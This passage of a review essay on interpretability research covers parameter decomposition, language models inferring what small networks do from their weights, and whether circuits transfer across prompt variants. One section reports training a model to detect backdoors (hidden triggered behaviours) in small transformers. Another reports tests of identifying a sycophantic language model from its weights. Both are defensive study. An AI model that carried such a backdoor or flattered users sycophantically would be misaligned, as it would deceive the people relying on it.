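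Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues set the removed nodes to their average activations, but Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit's correct predictions suggest that some of the OpenAI circuits reflect the full model. The objection also doesn't apply directly to the rules for single weights, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablate one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact.

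### Splitting the weights into components

Almost no weight in the dense models had a lasting description. One possible reason is that a single weight in a dense model belongs to several mechanisms at once. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and someone splits its weights into two components that add up to the original:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ |
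| Component A | 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| Component B | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |

Suppose also that x₁ = x₂ on all French text and x₁ = −x₂ on all computer code. Then component B contributes nothing on French and component A contributes nothing on code, so each component has a simple description. But the weight of 2 from x₁ to the first output is the sum of 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so the weight matters on both kinds of text.

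Parameter decomposition searches for such components in a trained network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Without the last condition, the whole network would count as a single component. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It then adds up only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

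The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one with features in superposition. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method required too many computing resources for a real language model. The researchers also had to choose in advance how many components an input should need, and the method worked only for a narrow range of choices.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with small pieces of a single matrix. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A small trained network estimates the piece's importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

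m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays whole. If g is 0, it may keep any fraction of its strength, and the network's output should not change. Training pushes the values of g down, so a piece keeps a high importance only if weakening it damages the output. This version recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy models and in harder ones where the first method struggled.

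### Choosing the most damaging ablations

Random ablation can miss combinations that matter. Suppose one piece adds 4 to a logit and another subtracts 4. Ablating just one changes the logit by 4, but ablating both leaves it unchanged, so if we only removed them together, we would conclude that neither matters. A search for small circuits can exploit such cancellations, which may explain some of Drori's results.

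At the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, a search for the ablations of supposedly unimportant pieces that do the most damage. Their training objective for adversarial parameter decomposition has five terms:

loss = β₁ × error under the adversary's ablations
+ β₂ × error under random ablations
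+ β₃ × total importance
+ β₄ × a penalty on pieces that are often important
+ β₅ × the part of the weights that the pieces leave out.

The numbers β₁ to β₅ set how much each term counts. Both errors are KL divergences from the original model's predictions. In some decompositions, the researchers had seen a single piece combine unrelated mechanisms, and the fourth term discourages this.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. Allowing more pieces didn't increase the number in use, whereas transcoders given more features tend to split broad features into narrower ones. The table shows how well the pieces reproduced the model:

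| Pieces included | Loss | Share of its training after which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses look worse in the last column than in the second, where the differences are small. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicts no better than it did about an eighth of the way through training.

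Many of the pieces have clear roles. For example, one piece in an attention layer responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", not "she" or "they". Its effect depends on whether an earlier word activates a matching piece, so a label based only on where the piece responds would be too broad.

### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They searched without an adversary for the smallest set of pieces that made this prediction, and found six. Four carry information about gender forward from "princess", and the other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With these pieces alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

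The six pieces are not a complete explanation. They are enough to produce "her", but not enough to suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. When an adversary can restore some of the other pieces, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. Searching with an adversary gave a set of 150 pieces, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack. The researchers describe a few main pathways among the 150 and don't claim to understand the rest.

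The researchers also edited the model by changing what one piece writes. That piece is active on the first character of emoticons, and the edit was meant to make the model complete them as surprised faces. It worked, with some effect on other text. A standard fine-tuning method had smaller side effects on both measures when trained on 947 examples. They say they chose this case because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so it isn't a typical test.

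The adversary also matters for combining explanations of different prompts. If unimportant pieces can be present or absent in any combination, the pieces that explain one sentence can be added to those that explain another, and the combined set will still work on both. Explanations of single inputs could then build up into a description of the whole model. The present decomposition doesn't fully meet this condition. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is the right goal, because a strong enough adversary can add up random interference from unused pieces until it changes the output. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough.

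## What can be told from the weights without running the network?

Bushnaq and colleagues had to run a network on a large amount of text to split its weights into components. Some questions should not require running the network, because its weights and design together determine its output for every possible input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asked why researchers don't train a model to turn another network's weights into an interpretation. In November 2026, several groups tried a simpler method, in which they gave a general-purpose language model a network's weights and asked what the network does.

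### Naming a game from its weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) use "weight-space programming" to mean reading and changing weights directly, without a training procedure. In one test, they printed the weights of four small game-playing networks on a grid and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to name each network's game without running any code. It correctly named Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. For the Breakout network, which had 17,253 weights, Astra reported 99% confidence in its answer.

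The prompt made this easier by labelling the inputs by role, such as "agent" and "moving objects", as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*. Each input also belonged to one square of the grid. In the Breakout network, the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, which suggests a paddle. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to calculate the size of the first-layer weights for each square, and thinks a person could name at least three of the games from the resulting heat maps. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the prompts to a much smaller model, which named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man in 46 to 65 minutes each.

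Astra also identified whether each of three small image generators draws circles, squares or triangles, although it drew the shapes as outlines and the generators produce filled ones. But it was wrong in all four attempts to tell, from the weights alone, which of two larger language models was sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with whatever answer the user suggested.

### A replication with controls

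Takehi and colleagues made only one to four attempts at most tasks and reported no controls. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before the first attempt at it. Ten of the networks were untrained, and Claude identified all ten as untrained.

For the game test, Kundu used four networks that play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The bytes had no labels and did not form a picture. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts: all five for Pong, all five for Freeway, four of five for Breakout and none for Ms. Pac-Man. A game counted as read if Claude named it correctly at least three times out of five and did not name it too often for the other networks. Pong, Freeway and Breakout passed.

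Claude worked out which bytes the network uses by picking out those with unusually large first-layer weights, and Kundu confirmed these choices by calculating the sizes of the weights. Claude then identified many of the bytes from memory rather than from the weights, because researchers have published lists of what each byte holds in popular Atari games. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Claude also found the bytes with large weights in the Ms. Pac-Man network, but recalled no list that fitted them.

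Kundu also reordered the units inside each network, which doesn't change the function, and Claude was still right in six of eight attempts. This control is weak because reordering also doesn't change the total size of the weights from each byte. Destroying the function is a more informative test. Liu and Yang (2026) report in *Computation, not weight access* that identification of the games fell to chance when researchers at the Alan Turing Institute scrambled the weights within each matrix.

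Claude did better with attention heads. Kundu trained three language models on Python code, Japanese written in Latin letters, and English, and removed their first and last layers. Claude could use code to calculate with the remaining 7.1 million weights, but could not run any layer. Each full model had one clear induction head, which copies from earlier in the text, and Claude's list included that head in all 15 runs. Claude multiplied each head's matrices together much as Elhage and colleagues had, without a hint from the prompt.

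Claude's lists for the Python model always included three extra heads. Claude also missed that model's strongest head for attending to the previous character, because it wrongly concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

### When expectation passes for reading

Kundu also asked which language each of these models had learned. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. If Kundu had tested only the English model, Claude would have been right in all five runs and would have seemed to read the language from the weights.

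The weights did contain a clue. Claude estimated how many separate directions the characters occupied and found far more in the Python model than in the others, but it still answered "English". A rule from probability shows how this can happen:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence.

Suppose a reader at first thinks a network is eight times as likely to be an English model as a Python model, then finds evidence that is four times as likely in a Python model as in an English one. The odds for English fall to 8 × ¼ = 2, so English is still the better guess. Claude may not reason this way, but the example shows why a test needs to include networks for which the expected answer is wrong.

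A network's shape can also suggest an answer. Kundu padded four networks for simple control tasks to eight inputs and four outputs so that their shape would not reveal the task, but LunarLander, a well-known task, happens to have the same shape. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, and was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested how expectation affects interpretation by changing the order of a classifier's outputs. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, has ten classes in a standard order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Claude, with no tools, recognised a network trained on it. When the vehicles were moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Claude still grouped these four together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it named the classes by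 their usual order, calling the automobile and truck outputs "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

Another classifier in the study identified land cover in satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude correctly linked a feature for dark green to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

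Some of Claude's conclusions could not have come from familiarity with a dataset. For example, two of the networks had received only three training updates, and Claude inferred the approximate number from their normalisation layers. These layers keep running averages that retain 90% of their old value at each update, so after three updates about 73% (0.9³) of the starting value remains. The study concludes that Claude combines accurate local calculations with expectations about familiar datasets. Most of the tests were run only once, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow about 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator.

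### Calculation and access to the weights

When a language model uses a calculator or code to analyze weights, it is less clear that the model "reads" them. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra read raw weights without code only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every real language model in the MIT study, it wrote Python programs.

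Liu and Yang tested the effects of calculation and access separately. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds 6. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. An attempt succeeded if the planted relationship had the right sign in the formula and at least half its strength in the network:

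| Weights in the network | Weights as text, no tools | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When Astra failed without tools, it had calculated how the output changes around one typical patient and applied those rates of change to every patient. The rates were correct for that patient but not for very different patients, just as an effective weight in a ReLU network can be correct in only one region of the input space.

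With a calculator, Astra did equally well whether it had the weights or could only ask for the network's predictions. Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered, rather than access to the weights. Their conclusion is convincing for the networks they tested, which have 20 input variables and outputs that change smoothly, so trying many input values reveals most of what the networks do. It is less convincing for a network that behaves differently on one rare input, because someone who only ran the network could easily miss that input.

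A correct description of a network can also mislead readers about the world. Even when Liu and Yang had planted nothing, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. The networks did contain these small effects, but the effects came from noise in training and did not exist in the simulated patients.

### A model trained to read weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour, so reading the weights could be especially useful for finding it. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to look for backdoors in the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

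Kabra and colleagues first trained a model to predict a target network's output from its weights. When the model had to compute a whole MLP layer in one step, its accuracy stopped at 45%. A classifier that ignored the layer's weights reached 45.1%, so the model had found a shortcut that did not use them. They then split the calculation into five steps and left the simpler operations to ordinary code, which raised accuracy on new targets to 99%.

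For the second stage, they trained a model to answer questions about harmless abnormalities, such as units that never activate. Its training data contained no backdoors. They then used its answers to score networks for signs of a backdoor. For a standard kind of backdoor, these scores separated the affected networks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93. Across four kinds, including some designed to be hard to detect, the AUC was 0.81. A simple statistic from the weights did slightly better on the standard kind but no better than chance on two others.

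These results suggest that training can produce a reader that works on unfamiliar backdoors. But at a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues say it detects statistical signs that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoor mechanism itself.

### Questions that the weights can settle

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. It distinguishes between questions that can be answered from the weights alone and questions that also depend on which inputs the network receives. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything.

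| What determines the right answer | Instances passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 (100%) |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 256 of 271 (94%) |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not see | 514 of 742 (69%) |

Astra had to find how many steps a network takes before its output repeats, a task that can be solved from the weights alone. The network feeds its activations back into itself and contains several counters. In one instance, two counters had periods of 152 and 428 steps, so they returned to the same pair of positions every 16,264 steps, the smallest number that both periods divide. Four more counters multiplied this by 488, 234, 66 and 220, giving a period of 26,966,815,349,760 steps. Runs were limited to 1,024 steps, so running the network could not have revealed the answer. Astra found the correct period from the weights in all 20 instances.

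A file of weights can also contain information about the training data. In another task, a classifier of cat and dog breeds had to work on photographs with some colour values missing, but Astra received no photographs. Estimating the missing values requires the covariance of the colour values. Haufe and colleagues needed the same kind of information to get from weights to patterns. The classifier's first normalisation layer stores the variance of each filter's output over the training photographs.

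Suppose three filters compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and their stored variances are 1, 1 and 3.6. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so

covariance = (3.6 − 1 − 1) / 2 = 0.8.

If both values average zero and x₂ is missing, the best linear estimate of x₂ is 0.8x₁. Astra solved 96 equations of this kind for 78 unknowns, wrote the estimates into the first layer, and passed 49 of 50 instances. The method should work as long as new photographs have roughly the same statistics as the training photographs.

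### An assumption that Astra did not check

Astra failed all ten instances of a task that seems easier. It had to rewrite the last layer of a 20-breed classifier so that each new class combined two similar breeds. Astra set each new class's weights to the average of the two breeds' weights, or close to it, and submitted the result without testing it.

To see why this fails, suppose the last layer receives two features. Breeds A and B have weights (4, 0) and (0, 4), and breeds C and D have (3, 0) and (3, 1). On a photograph of breed A with features (1, 0), the four scores are 4, 0, 3 and 3, so the original classifier correctly chooses A. The joined classes score as follows:

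| Rule for joining two breeds | Score for A or B | Score for C or D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| Larger of each two weights | 4 | 3 | Right |

Each photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging the weights is unsuitable. Taking the larger weights passed on eight of the ten networks. That rule relies on the features never being negative. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added this fact to the task, Astra found the rule on its own and also passed on eight.

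The same simplification can succeed or fail depending on whether Astra checks the assumption behind it. In one task, Astra proved from the signs of the weights that many ReLUs never changed their input, so it could safely combine those units into a linear map, and it passed all 70 instances. In another, it combined units without such a proof and tested the result only on artificial images, which did not reveal the error. It passed two of ten instances of the hardest version.

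Astra failed 243 times, 228 of them on tasks that depended on unseen real data. On those tasks, Astra failed 41% of the instances where it never ran the network and 20% of those where it ran the network at least once. The two percentages come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that more runs would have helped.

Newer models did much better on some of the hardest tasks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested them on 30 instances from ten tasks on which Astra had done worst:

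| Model | All 30 instances | The 15 that depend on unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 |
| ChatGPT Sol 6.1 | 57% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 |

Choosing instances where Astra did badly exaggerates its disadvantage, but this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Astra and its successor. Many of the failures therefore came from the reader's choice of method rather than a lack of information in the weights and the task.

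### Larger networks

Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The trained networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 parameters, and none of its networks is a large language model.

The best-known result for a larger model depended on running the model as well as examining its weights. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million parameters that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra first ran the model on practice problems to find out what was going wrong, then changed 0.016% of the weights, raising the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is equivalent to pushing the model's activations along a direction constructed from example texts.

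In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing different weights, near the model's output. Kundu found that part of this gain came from making the model's choice of words more random. A better score therefore isn't evidence that the editor understood how the original weights produced the problem.

Kundu got a positive result from weights alone on Gemma 3 270M, the language model used in the sycophancy test that Astra had failed. Claude picked the sycophantic version in all six runs. It had the model's vocabulary and embeddings, so it could calculate how strongly each attention head would copy an answer label such as "B". The six runs covered only three pairs of models, so random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

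Claude also had to say where in the network the sycophancy was. The heads it named from the weights put only about 8% of their attention on the user's suggestion, too little to pass Kundu's test. In six separate runs, Claude could also see where each head attended on prompts it had written, and each time it named heads that passed the test.

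## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts explain others?

Researchers looking for a circuit in a language model usually write several hundred prompts for one task, find the connections that matter on those prompts, and treat the result as the model's method for the task. However, a connection that matters on one set of prompts may not matter on another.

### Finding a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification. The model is given an incomplete sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small.

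Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the usual procedure. It treats the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers, with a connection from each part to every later part that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million. The researcher then takes four steps:

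1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the clue. Here, one replaces the second "John" with a random name, such as "Sarah", so that the sentence no longer favours "Mary" over "John".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the values that pass along every connection.
3. Run the original prompt again with one connection patched, meaning that it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The connection's score is the resulting change in the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
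4. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

Patching a million connections one at a time takes too long, so the popular method EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect on the output. Another method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and cuts each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.

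The averaging in step 4 makes sense if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't check whether it does.

### Measuring faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers patch every connection outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. Rai and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

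Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, such as "Mary" minus "John". m(G) is its value for the full model, m(C) its value when only the circuit's connections carry their original values, and m(∅) its value when every connection carries its corrupted value. If m(G) is 4, m(C) is 3.3 and m(∅) is 0.5, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8.

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference exactly. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that favour the wrong answer, and it falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the corrupted model.

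Early comparisons of circuits, reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), mostly counted the parts that circuits shared. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues reported that the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, which suggested that models reuse parts for different purposes. In the same year, however, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the best-known circuit for indirect object identification fails on some ordinary inputs.

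### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit still works when the task stays the same but the prompts look different. The four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "the fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and has to name the item in a given box.

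They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. For example, some prompts for indirect object identification had three people instead of two, and others replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each variant, always keeping 5% of the model's connections, and then tested each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

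They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred every time, which suggests that the model copies sequences of different lengths in much the same way.

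Most pairs transferred in one direction only. In Llama, the circuit found on sentences with three people scored 0.98 both on those sentences and on sentences with two people, where the two-person circuit itself scored 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three people. The harder prompts seem to have revealed connections that are necessary for sentences with three people but not for those with two.

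An item's place in a list can have a larger effect. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the eighth item scored 0.93 on those questions, while a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.27 on them. The two sets of prompts differed only in which box the question asked about. The eighth-item circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first item. The first-item circuit's score on those questions is 0.93 in the paper's main text but 0.80 in the full results.

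Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task, but some of these cases are stronger than others. Replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y" prevented transfer both ways in all three models. In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. One of the failures in Qwen is weaker evidence. The circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third item, which counts as a failure because that variant's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour.

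### One circuit for two tasks

A high score also does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues made this point by mixing two tasks on purpose. They searched for a single circuit in Llama using prompts that were half addition and half entity binding, then tested it on each task separately:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
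|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition. The circuit found on the mixture does well at both. Of its connections, 28% belong to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. Someone given this circuit and its two good scores might try to explain all its connections as steps in one procedure, although many matter for only half of the prompts.

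The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine tested with a cruder gradient method. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for only one of the tasks. Mixing can therefore happen without affecting the score, but it does not always happen.

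Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which connections matter on each prompt, group prompts with similar records, and find one circuit per group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within a single task, the method also largely separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random, so it can miss subtler differences.

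### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words in the prompts were, and found that two circuits can differ even when the model works in the same way.

Their main task was copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the sixth, whatever the words mean. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models were trained, and matched the bands for word length. Each band supplied one set of prompts, and a fifth set drew on all four. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times on each set, using new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

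The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Repeating the search with fresh prompts of the same kind therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. The low overlap between bands is thus weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

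They then looked at connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band. If the connections found only for rare words were specialized for those words, they should help on rare words and not on common ones. The researchers added each band's unique connections to a core of connections found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point.

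In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of that accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The models seem to have several routes that can perform the same task, and small incidental differences in the prompts affect which routes ACDC keeps.

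In a further test that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers took the model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts used words from the same band made almost no difference. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so it is weaker evidence about how the model computes it in earlier layers.

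The circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right 92% of the time on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. The gap was 5 to 9 percentage points in the next three models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the circuits' size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more connections, including most of those in the circuits for more common words. A gap as large as the one in the largest model might have counted as one-way transfer by Rai and colleagues' standard.

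The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" for a subject followed by a distracting noun of the opposite number. Connections specific to one band again helped almost as much on the other bands, and the looser core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But the uneven transfer between rare and common words reversed direction in four of the five models, so it does not seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

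### A task with two real mechanisms

These tests are informative only if they can detect when circuits are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task in which they could confirm that a model used two different mechanisms.

Each prompt began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different right answers.

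Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules during training. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. These ablations, done before the search for a circuit, confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the six models.

They then ran the same procedure as before on the six models:

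| | Same rule, new prompts | Different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of the borrowed circuit | nearly 100% | 58% |

The test was a choice between the two rules' answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Connections specific to one rule also gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms in a large language model could share many more parts, and this control doesn't show whether the tests would tell them apart.

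### Scores that depend on the level of detail

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later parts, and a circuit includes only one of those connections. A strict test patches the other 49. A coarser test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as the usual one, leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

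The researchers applied both tests to the core of connections found in all five conditions. The core's accuracy was higher on the coarse test than on the other, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit could therefore appear nearly complete on the coarse test, because much of its success came from connections outside it.

In comparisons between prompts, two circuits with the same heads but different connections can look almost the same under the coarse test, so the test could hide a difference in how they transfer. The early finding that two tasks share 78% of their heads also came from comparing whole heads, so it doesn't show how many of the connections between those heads were the same.

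### New samples and new sentence templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguished three reasons why results vary: a new sample of similar prompts, a new way of phrasing the task, and differences between individual prompts.

Part of the variation between samples comes from the way EAP-IG scores connections. It multiplies the total change in a connection's value, from the corrupted prompt to the original, by the average rate at which the output responds. Suppose the value rises by 1 in the first half of the shift between prompts and by 9 in the second, and the output responds at a rate of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The connection changes the output by 1 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 1, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5.

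Wu and colleagues instead multiply the rate in each step by the change in that step, which gives the correct score of 1 in this example. In their experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, circuits found with this method on different samples of the same prompts overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. But the new circuits were not consistently more faithful.

Even with better scoring, circuits differed depending on how a task was phrased. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 Small. The sentences followed various templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] that the [nouns] [verb]". The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits for indirect object identification and a task about dates also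 differed between templates.

One pair of sentences shows what can go wrong. The researchers took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent". They measured the probability of verbs with the right number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong number:

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
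| The senators … | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers … | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

On the sentence about teachers, the borrowed circuit moved the choice of verb in the wrong direction. Editing that circuit to change the model's behaviour could therefore have the opposite of the intended effect on another kind of sentence. This result comes from a single pair, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

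Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways. They also tested whether weight-sparse models avoid this problem, using the models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. On the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with a similar loss. Removing more weights increased the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks. So there is no clear sign that sparse training gives a model a single circuit that covers every template.

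*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for the same kind of task. Its agreement circuit also works on other artificial templates, natural sentences and new words. The circuit reproduced 83% of the behaviour on the original template and between 81% and 88% on altered versions, except when an adverb was added just before the verb. Values from the circuit on other templates also worked on the simplest template, but values from the simplest template did not work well on the others.

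### When a bad score is misleading

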